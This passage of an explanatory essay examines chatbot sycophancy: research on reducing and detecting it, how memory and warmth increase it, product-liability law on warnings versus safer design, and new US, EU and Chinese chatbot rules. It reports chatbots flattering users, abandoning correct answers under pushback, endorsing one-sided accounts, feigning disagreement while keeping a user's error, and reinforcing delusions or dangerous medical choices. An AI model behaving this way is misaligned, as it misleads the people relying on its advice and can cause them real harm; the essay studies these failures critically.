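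Training on both skills at once worked better. In 9 of the 16 combinations, the models gave in less and used evidence better. In the case with the 50-point loss, joint training still reduced giving in by 26 points and slightly improved the use of evidence. So developers can sometimes avoid the trade-off, but not reliably with these methods.

A bad test can also make the trade-off look worse than it is. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before giving a final answer. If *a* is the share of answers that were right at first, *k* the share of those that the model abandons, and *c* the share of wrong answers that it corrects, the challenge changes accuracy by

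$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

With very short replies, one model abandoned 8.4 percent of its right answers and corrected 12.3 percent of its wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With room for a full reply, it abandoned 13.6 percent and corrected 43.2 percent. It had started with 66 percent right, so accuracy rose by

$$0.34 \times 0.432 - 0.66 \times 0.136 \approx 0.057$$

or 5.7 points. A test that counted only abandoned answers would have rated the second setup as more sycophantic, although it left users with more correct answers.

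A chatbot that agrees with users less often doesn't necessarily give them better answers. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines a method that trains a model on prompts explicitly asking for sycophancy, in the hope that it will learn to be sycophantic only when asked. On arithmetic problems in which the user gave a wrong answer, the method reduced agreement by up to 55.3 percentage points. But the model rejected the mistake and gave the right answer less than 0.6 percent of the time. It mostly refused, gave no usable answer, or seemed to disagree but kept the user's mistake.

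### Warmth, memory and long conversations

Companies also want their chatbots to be kind, which can make sycophancy harder to remove. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in 2026 that models trained to be warm and empathetic became more sycophantic and less reliable. Anthropic gives a similar explanation for its results on relationships. It thinks training Claude to be helpful and empathetic makes it harder for the model to stay neutral when a user pushes back and tells only one side of the story.

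A chatbot can be both frank and warm, though. In the *Science* study of personal conflicts, making the chatbot's tone warmer did not detectably change its influence, which suggests that the harm comes from endorsing the user's side. A developer could try to keep the sympathetic tone while making the chatbot's judgments franker. But training for one seems to affect the other, and users may like the result less, as they did the accuracy-first chatbot in Naveed and Fain's experiment.

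Memory, which companies sell as a way to make chatbots more useful, can also make them more sycophantic. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, then asked five models for personal advice with and without that history. A memory profile, which summarizes what a chatbot knows about its user, increased overly agreeable advice by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT-5.1, so the increase isn't inevitable.

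For Llama 4 Scout, the profile made no significant difference, but the students' full conversations increased agreement by 25 percent. Even artificial conversations unrelated to the user increased it by 15 percent. A model that does well on single questions may therefore do worse after weeks of use.

Jain and colleagues also examined whether political explanations came to reflect the user's views. The explanations did so only if the model could infer those views from the history, while overly agreeable advice didn't depend on that. A company that reduces one form of sycophancy therefore can't assume it has reduced the other.

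### Detecting sycophancy in a live conversation

If developers can't remove sycophancy completely, they could try to detect it as it happens and send the user a targeted notice. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* collected 290,460 replies and trained programs to recognize, from the reply alone, when a model had reversed its verdict to match the user's preference.

The best program averaged 64.7 percent accuracy across five families of models, where guessing would score 50 percent. Its average AUROC was 70.1 percent, meaning it ranked a random sycophantic reply above a random non-sycophantic one about 70 percent of the time. On replies from GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, all the programs did little better than guessing. Training on a larger mix of models raised the AUROC to 79.5 percent on OpenAI's models, but sycophancy in a new model's replies can still be hard to detect.

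Even a much better detector would produce many false alarms if sycophancy is rare. Suppose a company checks 10,000 conversations with a detector that catches 65 percent of the sycophantic ones and correctly clears 65 percent of the others. If 9 percent are sycophantic, as in Anthropic's study of guidance, the detector catches 585 of the 900 sycophantic conversations. It also flags 35 percent of the other 9,100, or 3,185, so about 84 percent of the notices would be wrong.

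Anthropic classed about 6 percent of all conversations as requests for guidance, so sycophantic guidance makes up about 0.54 percent of the total. The table shows the results at both rates, and with a hypothetical detector that is right 95 percent of the time.

| Detector accuracy | Sycophantic share | Correct notices | False alarms | Share of notices that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 9% | 585 | 3,185 | 84% |
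| 65% | 0.54% | 35 | 3,481 | 99% |
| 95% | 9% | 855 | 455 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.54% | 51 | 497 | 91% |

The example combines two definitions of sycophancy, so it shows the scale of the problem but doesn't predict results for a real product. A company could also send notices only when the detector was very confident, which would reduce false alarms but miss more sycophancy. It should check only conversations in which sycophancy is common, such as those about relationships. Otherwise most notices would appear on replies that weren't sycophantic, and users would soon have good reason to ignore the notices.

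A developer can privately ask its model the same question without the user's opinion and compare the answers, which is a better test than judging a reply by its wording. If the answers differ, the developer could show the user a notice such as "Without your stated preference, this chatbot gave the opposite advice." But a developer that already had the neutral answer could show that instead, so the notice would mainly be useful for replies already sent.

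Detectors that are too inaccurate for individual notices can still help developers compare two versions of a chatbot. If sycophancy fell from 9 percent to 4.5 percent of conversations, the 65 percent detector would flag 37.7 percent of conversations before the change and about 36.4 percent after it. A company could reliably detect that difference with about 20,000 conversations from each version. The comparison is fair only if the detector makes mistakes equally often on both versions, so people would have to check a sample from each.

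### Which safer version, and how to measure it

A court looking for a safer alternative to the April 2025 update could point to the earlier version, which OpenAI restored within days. For GPT-4o in general, it could point to GPT-5, which cut measured sycophancy by more than half and still became ChatGPT's default model. But GPT-5 came out only in August 2025, so someone harmed earlier would need evidence that OpenAI could have trained GPT-4o the same way. The method was fairly ordinary, since OpenAI already trained its models with several reward signals and needed to add one for sycophancy.

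No model tested so far is completely free of sycophancy, so a regulator couldn't simply prohibit it. The regulator could instead require each new version of a chatbot to beat the previous one, or a fixed score, on a test that outsiders run with prompts the developer hasn't seen. The testers would ask each question with and without the user's opinion, and would include both objections that should change the chatbot's answer and objections that shouldn't. They would also need to test with memory switched on and partway through long conversations. Reporting the results separately for facts, personal conflicts and praise would keep a company from using an improvement in one area to hide a failure in another.

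Researchers have already used most of these methods, so such a test is feasible for false claims and for judgments of what someone has done. Omissions are harder to test because graders would need a list of what a frank adviser would have mentioned. An accountant could write that list for a food truck's budget in an afternoon, but two marriage counselors might not agree on one for a couple's quarrel.

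## Does a warning excuse the maker from a safer design?

Developers know several ways to make a chatbot less sycophantic, but all of them take more work than posting a warning. If OpenAI put a clear warning about sycophancy above every ChatGPT conversation, it could argue that users had accepted the risk and that it had no duty to change the model. Many American courts once accepted that argument for other products, but most have since rejected it, as has the European Union. A warning can still protect a company in other ways.

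### How American law changed

The older rule comes from the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts (1965). Under comment j to section 402A, a seller who gives a warning may assume that people will read and follow it, and the product is not defective if it is safe when they do. Courts took this to mean that they had no need to examine the design if the warning was adequate, as Hanson and Kysar explain in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously* (1999).

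The Restatement (Third) dropped comment j, which its drafters called "unfortunate language". Under comment l to section 2, a maker that can reasonably design a risk out of a product must do so if a warning would leave a "significant residuum" of that risk. A warning may not reach users, or they may be inattentive or have little reason to follow it. Warnings are therefore not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design". But if no reasonable safer design exists, an adequate warning is normally enough.

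The Texas Supreme Court's *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998) applied the new rule to a warning that nobody criticized. Roberto Martinez was inflating a 16-inch Goodrich tire on a 16.5-inch rim when the tire exploded and the wheel struck his head. A label on the tire, with a picture of a worker flying through the air, told users never to combine those sizes and never to lean over a tire while inflating it. Martinez had seen the label and was leaning over the tire. He assumed the rim was also 16 inches because a 16-inch tire had just come off it.

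Martinez argued that a stronger steel wire in the tire's inner edge would have prevented the explosion. Goodyear had started using such a wire in some tires in 1977, and Goodrich did the same in 1991, a year after it made the tire that injured him. The jury found the tire defective, and the Texas Supreme Court upheld the verdict by five votes to four. The majority said jurors could weigh the warning label along with the cost of the stronger wire and the likelihood of injury, but Goodrich couldn't use the label to keep them from considering the design. Goodrich's engineer had agreed at trial that design matters more than warnings, because people may miss a warning but always encounter the design.

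The four dissenters also rejected comment j, but they thought this label should have decided the case. A stronger wire would only have raised the pressure at which a mismatched tire exploded, while anyone who obeyed the label would have been safe. In the trial record, only one other person claimed an injury from a tire with such a label.

The two sides disagreed mainly about how much risk remained despite the label. For a sycophancy banner, the best evidence is Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, whose results are compatible with a benefit of at most about a fifth of a standard deviation. A plaintiff would argue that most of the risk remains. The company would reply that the experiment didn't measure how much the chatbot influenced people in the first place.

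### Why people don't follow good warnings

The drafters of comment l cited a 1994 article by the law professor Howard Latin, *"Good" Warnings, Bad Products, and Cognitive Limitations*. As Hanson and Kysar summarize it, comment j assumes consumers who read a warning, work out the risk and choose as much safety as they want. Latin thought it more realistic to assume that people make mistakes and let their attention lapse. Many never read warnings, and he gave several reasons why those who do may still not follow them:

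- Most uses of a product end safely, so people come to expect that the next one will too.
- People play down information that conflicts with a choice they have already made. Someone who loves a Corvette's power may not dwell on its dangers, especially if the warning arrives after the purchase.
- They overestimate their own ability to avoid harm.
- They value removing a risk completely much more than reducing it, so they may not bother with a precaution that only helps somewhat.

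These reasons apply to chatbots at least as well as to cars. A driver who nearly crashes learns something about the car, but a user who receives bad advice in a flattering reply may remember it as a good conversation and trust the chatbot more.

### The case for letting users choose

The reasons for comment j still have some merit. In *Individual Rationality, Hazard Warnings, and the Foundations of Tort Law*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi begins by imagining a world where everyone is rational and knows every risk. People would weigh safety against other benefits and choose the right amount of it, so they would need neither warnings nor liability. Real consumers fall well short of this, but the example shows why an informed choice deserves some respect. Some forum users in Noshin and colleagues' study wanted validation, and a court that made companies remove it would take away something those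 users valued.

Other scholars, whom Hanson and Kysar call the "Over-Estimators", believe that consumers already exaggerate the dangers of products, partly because accidents are more vivid than uneventful use. On this view, greater liability would put even more people off useful products. Latin replied that publicity about any one hazard fades, and that most hazards never get much publicity.

Safer designs also cost money, and every buyer pays for them. The dissenters in *Martinez* objected that this makes careful users subsidize careless ones. They quoted *Hansen v. Sunnyside Products* (1997), in which a California court pointed out that a power saw would look absurdly dangerous if jurors had to ignore its instructions and warnings. For a chatbot, a safer design may reduce quality. Ma and colleagues found that training models to resist unsupported objections often made them worse at accepting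 real corrections.

Companies also value predictability. A maker can check whether its product has a label, but it can't easily tell how safe a jury will want the design to be, as In Compliance Magazine's *The Duty to Warn* complains.

The argument from choice is strongest when the buyer understands the risk. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), New York's highest court considered a school bus sold without a backup alarm, which the manufacturer had offered as an option and the bus company had declined. The court held that a manufacturer may leave a safety feature to the buyer if the buyer knows the product thoroughly, the product is reasonably safe without the feature in normal use, and the buyer can weigh the benefits and risks in its own circumstances. A bus company knows the conditions in its own parking lot, but most people who ask a chatbot for advice don't know when it is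 flattering them, so they would struggle to meet the first and third conditions.

Respect for users' choices may also favor an optional setting over a warning banner. A company could make its chatbot frank by default and let adults turn on a gentler mode. That would serve users who want comfort without exposing other users to the same risk. It would not help third parties who made no choice, such as the woman who says ChatGPT fueled her stalker's delusions.

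### Remove the hazard, guard against it, then warn

Safety engineers rank remedies much as comment l does. They try to remove a hazard first, then guard people against whatever they can't remove, and warn only about the rest. For a machine with an exposed blade, they would replace the blade with something harmless if possible, then fit a cover, and finally add a label. Replacing the blade protects everyone, including people who wouldn't follow a label every time they used the machine.

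*Deception in Marketing*, a paper on consumer product warnings, concludes that safer designs and guards usually prevent injuries better than warnings do, but that makers still need prominent and explicit warnings where some danger remains. It also suggests that advertising can defeat a warning, since people who already believe a product is safe have no reason to look for one. A company that promotes its chatbot as a wise adviser would have the same problem with a banner telling people not to trust the chatbot's advice.

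For sycophancy, removing the hazard means training the model differently. One possible guard is the UK AI Security Institute's method of turning a user's statement into a question before the model answers it. A warning banner comes last, so a company following this order would have to reduce the problem first, though it would probably still need some warning.

The EU has written the engineers' order into law. Its machinery rules have long required makers to design out hazards, then add protection, then inform users of the remaining risks. Article 9 of the EU's 2024 AI Act has a similar list for high-risk AI systems. Providers must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls, where appropriate, for risks they can't eliminate. They must also give information, and sometimes training, to the organizations that use the system.

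Article 9 probably doesn't apply to ChatGPT in ordinary use. The high-risk category covers particular purposes, such as screening job applicants, grading students and assessing creditworthiness, but not advice about a food truck or a quarrel. A company that adapted a general-purpose chatbot to screen applicants could take on these duties. Separate provisions require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but they don't rank better design above warnings. The high-risk duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

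### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive is more relevant to chatbots because it expressly covers software, including software that people use over the internet. It applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Products already on the market by then remain under the 1985 directive, so courts may have to decide when an updated chatbot counts as a new product.

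Under the new directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take labels and instructions into account. But according to the directive's recitals, explanatory passages that guide courts but aren't binding, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable side effect. Unlike many American courts, the directive doesn't require the injured person to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

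A maker is normally not liable for a defect that probably arose after the product went on the market. That defense fails if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the maker still controlled the product. A company still controls a chatbot that runs on its own computers, so OpenAI could not escape liability for an update like the one in April 2025 by showing that an earlier version had been safe.

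The maker has a defense if it can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available. For a product still under its control, knowledge gained after the launch also counts. A developer that launched a chatbot in January, kept control of it, and learned of a new harmful behavior in June could therefore not rely in December on what scientists had known at launch. A member state can remove the defense for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it.

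The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognized harm to mental health, but not purely financial losses. A user hospitalized with psychosis could bring a claim, but the man with the food truck couldn't recover his savings. Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms of use.

A chatbot company could still argue that it supplied information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice applied the old directive to a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. One reader did so and had a skin reaction, but the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's advice is produced by software, and the same fault can affect millions of conversations, but courts will have to decide whether that is enough to treat its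 advice differently.

### Disclaimers and terms of use

In May 2025, ChatGPT's warnings about errors helped OpenAI win *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case in a Georgia state court. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the summary falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of fraud and embezzlement (Covington, *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI*, 2025). Riehl knew that ChatGPT invented things and had seen its disclaimers, and he established within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

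According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the disclaimers helped show that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact. They were also evidence that OpenAI had tried to prevent harm from errors. The judge rejected the argument that releasing a chatbot known to make mistakes was negligent in itself, because that would make OpenAI liable no matter how careful it had been. Walters's case had other weaknesses, including his admission that he had suffered no actual damages.

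The ruling gives makers less protection in a sycophancy case. Defamation depends partly on how a reasonable reader would understand a statement, so a notice that changes that understanding can keep the statement from being defamatory. Product liability concerns whether an unsafe product injured someone. If a user believed a flattering reply and came to harm, the notice did not prevent the injury, even if a more skeptical reader would have doubted the reply. Goldman also cautions that such a weak case gives limited guidance about later ones.

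In the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT caused or contributed to his death, and cited a term of use in which users agree not to treat the chatbot's output as their only source of truth (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *OpenAI denies ChatGPT's responsibility in lawsuit over liability for teen's suicide*). PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* (2025) quotes another passage of the filing, in which OpenAI notes that its policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

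The misuse argument has a serious weakness, because makers generally have to allow for misuse they can foresee. Before releasing its models, OpenAI tested them on conversations about suicide, which is strong evidence that it expected such conversations. The limit on liability is weaker still. Under section 18 of the Restatement (Third), a seller's disclaimers and similar contract terms don't defeat a valid product liability claim for personal injury. The terms may matter more if a court decides ChatGPT is a service, or if the user's loss is only financial.

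Terms of use can also change while the product stays the same. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes a rule against using ChatGPT for tailored legal or medical advice unless a licensed professional is involved. OpenAI said it had not changed how the model behaved. Brenda Leong, a lawyer who advises on AI, said the aim was to shift as much responsibility as possible to users.

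In *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for lawyers, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) doubt that such terms help much in front of a jury. In their hypothetical trials, jurors pay little attention to disclaimers once they see internal emails and A/B tests comparing what the company released with what it could have built. A plaintiff suing OpenAI would have similar evidence, because the company released the April 2025 update after a favorable A/B test despite its testers' doubts.

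### When a federal label blocks the claim

A warning can also defeat a lawsuit through preemption, in which federal law overrides conflicting state law. Most product liability claims arise under state law, so Congress can bar them by regulating the warning label.

In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court considered a suit over the death of Rose Cipollone, who began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. Congress had required a warning on cigarette packs since the mid-1960s. The Court held that the original 1965 law did not bar suits for damages. But a 1969 law prohibited states from imposing any health-based "requirement or prohibition" on advertising for properly labeled cigarettes. The Court held that this law barred claims that later advertising should have carried stronger warnings, because a successful suit would in effect impose such a requirement. Claims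 for intentional fraud and broken promises could proceed.

The Court returned to the subject in *Monsanto v. Durnell*, ruling 7–2 for Monsanto on June 25, 2026 (Hjelmaas, 2026, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). John Durnell had persuaded a Missouri jury that Monsanto should have warned that its weedkiller Roundup could cause cancer. The Environmental Protection Agency had approved Roundup's label without that warning. Federal pesticide law bars states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones, and the Court held that Durnell's claim would impose such a requirement (Holland & Knight, 2026).

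Greenberg Traurig's *SCOTUS Holds FIFRA Expressly Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026) notes that the jury had rejected Durnell's claims of defective design and negligence. The ruling therefore removed the only claim he had won. Other plaintiffs may still be able to argue that a pesticide's design is defective, because the Supreme Court said in *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005) that a duty to design a reasonably safe product is not a labeling requirement. FBT Gibbons' *Supreme Court Backs Monsanto in Fight Against Roundup Warning Claims* suggests that *Durnell* may reach beyond warning claims, because the Court relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic*, an earlier case that also barred design claims. But *Riegel* concerned medical devices, and the federal law on those isn't limited to labels. The pesticide law's preemption clause covers only labeling and packaging, so extending it to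 design would be a large step.

Dechert (2026) says the decision may affect other products with federally regulated labels, including over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics. It doesn't protect chatbot companies now, because no federal agency approves their warnings. But if Congress required a standard sycophancy banner and copied the clause from the pesticide law, a company that displayed the banner could defeat claims that it should have warned people better, even if the banner had no effect. Congress could avoid this by stating in the law that compliance doesn't bar such claims.

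### A user who saw the banner

In a hypothetical case, a woman with epilepsy has gone two years without a seizure and tells a chatbot she plans to stop taking her tablets. A banner above the chat reads, "This chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong. Check medical decisions with a doctor." She has seen it many times. The chatbot praises her for listening to her body and doesn't mention that stopping suddenly is dangerous. A week later she has a seizure on the stairs and breaks her hip. The example assumes that a court would treat the chatbot as a product.

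Her failure-to-warn claim is weak. The company told her about the risk it knew of and gave her a precaution that would probably have prevented the injury. Bexis (2015), who writes for lawyers defending drug and device makers, points out that a company that gave an adequate warning wins without having to argue about causation. If she argued that the banner should have warned her that the chatbot leaves out dangers, she would have to show that she would have followed a better banner after ignoring this one. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment wouldn't help her, because their longer warning did not clearly work better than the short one.

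The same experiment is more useful for her design claim. If better wording makes little difference, a banner leaves much of the risk in place, which is a reason under comment l to require a safer design. The company would answer that the chatbot was safe for anyone who checked with a doctor, and a court that still followed comment j might accept this. Even in that court, the argument would be harder to make if the banner had warned only that the chatbot may be too agreeable, because users would have had no clear instruction to follow.

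Under the Restatement (Third), she would also have to identify a reasonable alternative design, such as a less sycophantic model that the company had already built. The alternative wouldn't qualify if it introduced equal or greater dangers. The company could argue that a less sycophantic chatbot might contradict patients whose doctors really had told them to stop a drug. Her lawyers would need tests showing that the alternative could distinguish those patients from patients like her.

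She would then have to prove that the safer model would probably have prevented her injury. Suppose that the older model was certain to flatter her, that the safer one was 69 percent less likely to, like GPT-5 in OpenAI's A/B test, and that a frank reply had a 70 percent chance of persuading her to keep taking the tablets. The chance that the safer model would have prevented the injury is then

$$0.69 \times 0.70 \approx 0.48$$

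which is just short of the "more likely than not" that civil courts generally require. So a design can be much safer on average and still not win the case for a particular person. She could get better evidence by having an expert run her conversation through the safer model several hundred times and count the frank replies. The company would have to give the expert access to the model, which a court could order.

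California law, which will govern many of the suits against OpenAI, is more favorable to her. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), she could win by showing that the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Or she could show that its design caused her injury, and the company would then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The banner could help the company on both points, by lowering users' expectations and, under *Hansen*, by counting in the weighing of risks. But it would not automatically defeat her claim, and no court has yet decided how much such a banner should count. Garcia's settlement with Character.AI left her design claim undecided, as Mondaq notes.

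Even if she won, the banner could reduce her damages, because many states reduce an award by the injured person's share of the blame. The jury in *Cipollone* assigned 80 percent of the responsibility to Rose Cipollone for choosing to smoke. The jury in *Martinez* found that the injured man had not been negligent, although he had seen the label. Much could depend on the rest of the woman's conversation. If she had asked whether she really needed to see a doctor, and the chatbot had replied that she knew her own body best, the company's own chatbot would have talked her out of following the warning.

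## Do chatbot laws require notices or safer behavior?

Most new American chatbot laws in 2025 required only disclosures, according to *Everything You Need to Know About U.S. AI Legislation and Regulation*, a set of slides from the law firm FKKS. By the end of 2026, several states had also passed rules on how chatbots may behave toward children, and New York had explicitly banned sycophancy toward children. Adults still mostly get a notice that the chatbot isn't human, and experiments suggest that such notices do little about sycophancy. No law or bill described here specifically requires a company to warn users that its chatbot may flatter them.

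### What the attorneys general asked for

On December 9, 2025, 42 attorneys general sent a letter to 13 chatbot companies. The Iowa Attorney General's copy contains 16 demands, only two of which concern messages to users. The attorneys general wanted companies to keep a warning about "unintended and potentially harmful outputs" permanently visible on the screen where people type, and to notify users exposed to harmful sycophantic or delusional replies. Four more demands would make information public, including complaint statistics and the results of safety tests before each release.

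Most of the attorneys general's other requests concern the product or the company's management. They asked companies to test models for harmful sycophancy before release and to recall any they couldn't fix. They wanted regulators to be able to review independent audits, and outside researchers to be able to publish without the company's approval. They also asked companies to keep revenue from influencing safety decisions and to train the people who rate models' answers.

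Several of these demands address what went wrong with the GPT-4o update. After the update proved popular with users, OpenAI released it without testing it for sycophancy.

The two user notices are weaker. A company could satisfy the wording of the on-screen warning without mentioning flattery, and people tend to stop noticing a permanent message. Notifying exposed users would require a reliable detector, which no company is known to have. The letter itself had no legal force, but the attorneys general asked for commitments by January 16, 2026, and they have the power to sue.

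### The rules in December 2026

California's SB 243 is typical of the earlier laws. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), a company must disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. Every three hours, it must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. It must also have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts and state that companion chatbots "may not be suitable for some minors". This general warning doesn't name any behavior to watch for. The law has been in effect since January 1, 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026).

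New York acted first, in May 2025. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) describes a similar combination there of repeated reminders that the user is not talking to a human and referrals to crisis services.

The table compares these laws with the main later ones. It uses the introduced versions of the two federal bills from 2025, the GUARD Act and the AI LEAD Act, and the draft of China's rules that its internet regulator published.

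| Rule | What users must be told | What the product or company must do | Covers general-purpose chatbots? | Names sycophancy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 (in force) | It is an AI, if they could be misled; it may not suit some minors | Have a suicide protocol; limit sexual content for known minors | Probably | No |
| California SB 1119, "Adam's Law" (mostly from July 2027) | Children: periodic AI notices | Assess risks, undergo audits, limit children's time, curb flattery of children | Probably | "Excessive praise or flattery" |
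| New York companion law (in force) | It is not human, every three hours | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to help | Unclear | No |
| New York S9051B (from January 2027) | Nothing further | Avoid 12 features with minors and users of unchecked age | Yes | Yes, without defining it |
| Washington HB 2225 (enacted) | It is an AI, every three hours, or hourly for minors | Curb manipulation of minors | Unclear | "Excessive praise" |
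| Oregon SB 1546 (enacted) | It is an AI; minors get break reminders | Curb manipulation of minors | Unclear | No |
| Colorado HB 1263 (enacted) | It is an AI, every three hours | Curb emotional dependence in minors | Probably | No |
| Federal KIDS Act (passed the House) | It is an AI | Provide breaks and mental health safeguards | Unclear | No |
| Federal GUARD Act (bill) | It is an AI, every 30 minutes; it is not a licensed professional | Check ages; keep minors off companion chatbots | Yes, for notices | No |
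| Federal AI LEAD Act (bill) | Foreseeable risks, through adequate warnings | Use reasonable care in design, or face liability | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (applies from August 2026) | It is an AI, unless that is obvious | Mark generated content as artificial | Yes | No |
| China, human-like AI (December 2025 draft) | It is an AI; take a break after two hours | Detect dependence; have a person take over in a suicide crisis | If they engage users emotionally | No |

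The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over both defective design and inadequate warnings, which would settle an issue OpenAI is still disputing in court. In the EU's AI Act, Article 50 does almost nothing about sycophancy. Article 5 bans some manipulative AI, but it refers to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", which poorly describes behavior that nobody intended.

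*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed 16 state laws enacted before New York and California passed their newest ones. Fourteen of them require an AI disclosure, and only Maine's has no other requirement marked. Legislators have usually combined notices with other measures, most often on self-harm or the protection of minors. Washington's was the only enacted law marked for sycophancy.

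### Three bans on flattery

Washington's law lists excessive praise and imitating a romantic partner as manipulative techniques, according to Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots* (2026). It applies if the operator knows the user is a minor or aims the chatbot at minors. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* says companies must take reasonable measures against techniques that create or prolong an emotional relationship. This requirement may not cover a chatbot that flatters a teenager's business plan.

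Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that Oregon's law, unlike SB 243, also restricts manipulative techniques. Colorado focuses on dependence. The Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* describes a duty to prevent statements that "simulate emotional dependence", and another General Assembly summary says companies may not give minors incentives to use the chatbot more.

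California went further in September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text. Companies that let children use their chatbots must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbots from using praise or flattery "disproportionate to the context". This standard resembles Li and colleagues' comparison with what an honest adviser would have said, but it covers only praise and flattery. The clause wouldn't cover a chatbot that agreed with a 16-year-old's false belief that food trucks need no permit.

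The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), or S9051B, is the broadest of these laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026. It bars outputs to minors that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user", and it also protects adults whose age the company hasn't checked with an approved method. It covers any generative AI that holds a conversation and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. If the man with the food truck lived in New York and had never proved his age, the ban would cover his chatbot.

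The New York law doesn't define sycophancy or excuse companies that take reasonable care. Justine Gluck told the Associated Press that several of its categories are so broad that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The 106 researchers whom Ye and colleagues surveyed also disagreed about where to draw that line, at least for the subtler forms of sycophancy.

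Penalties can reach $25,000 per violation. Suppose a company's chatbot has 10,000 conversations with minors who want advice, and 9 percent are sycophantic, the rate Anthropic found in its own study of guidance. If a court counted each sycophantic conversation as one violation, the maximum would be

$$10{,}000 \times 0.09 \times \$25{,}000 = \$22.5\text{ million}$$

A company could respond by making its chatbot more frank with everyone. It could also verify ages and keep the old behavior for adults, or stop letting minors use the chatbot. OpenAI already has separate features for teenagers, so improvements for children may not reach adults.

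The attorney general can write regulations that make the ban more precise, such as a limit on how often a chatbot may change its answer to suit the user.

Both states also restrict chatbots in ways that could reduce sycophancy even if nobody recognizes it. New York's law bars a chatbot from using personal information that a covered user gave in an earlier session. California requires companies to turn off memory of past conversations for children by default, with somewhat more flexible rules for users aged 16 and 17. Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made several models more agreeable, so these rules address a plausible cause. It is also much easier for an inspector to check whether memory is off than to judge whether a compliment was excessive.

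Adam's Law requires a risk assessment before a company releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot that children can use. An update counts as a substantial modification if it "materially changes" how the chatbot works or performs, which would arguably have included the GPT-4o update. Companies must also have independent audits by 2029, although smaller companies are exempt until 2032. A company has to mitigate the risks it finds, but psychological harm counts only if it is severe and a reasonable child could foreseeably suffer it. An assessment could therefore leave out the small shifts in attitude that most sycophancy experiments have measured.

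### What states have alleged against OpenAI

Attorneys general also began enforcing existing laws while legislators wrote new ones. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, in June 2026. On October 14, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits in their own courts, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). At least five of these nine states, including Florida, had signed the 2025 letter.

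AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that eight states claim OpenAI violated their consumer protection laws by hurting children and deceiving adults. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan attacks. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, accused the company of telling the public that ChatGPT is safe even though it does these things.

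This account is harsher than the 2025 letter, in which the attorneys general wrote that training on user approval can make a chatbot sycophantic "in ways unintended by the developer". The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI wanted people to enjoy ChatGPT and return to it, and flattery was a by-product it discovered but didn't fully fix. But evidence that OpenAI tolerated sycophancy wouldn't prove that it designed the chatbot to flatter people.

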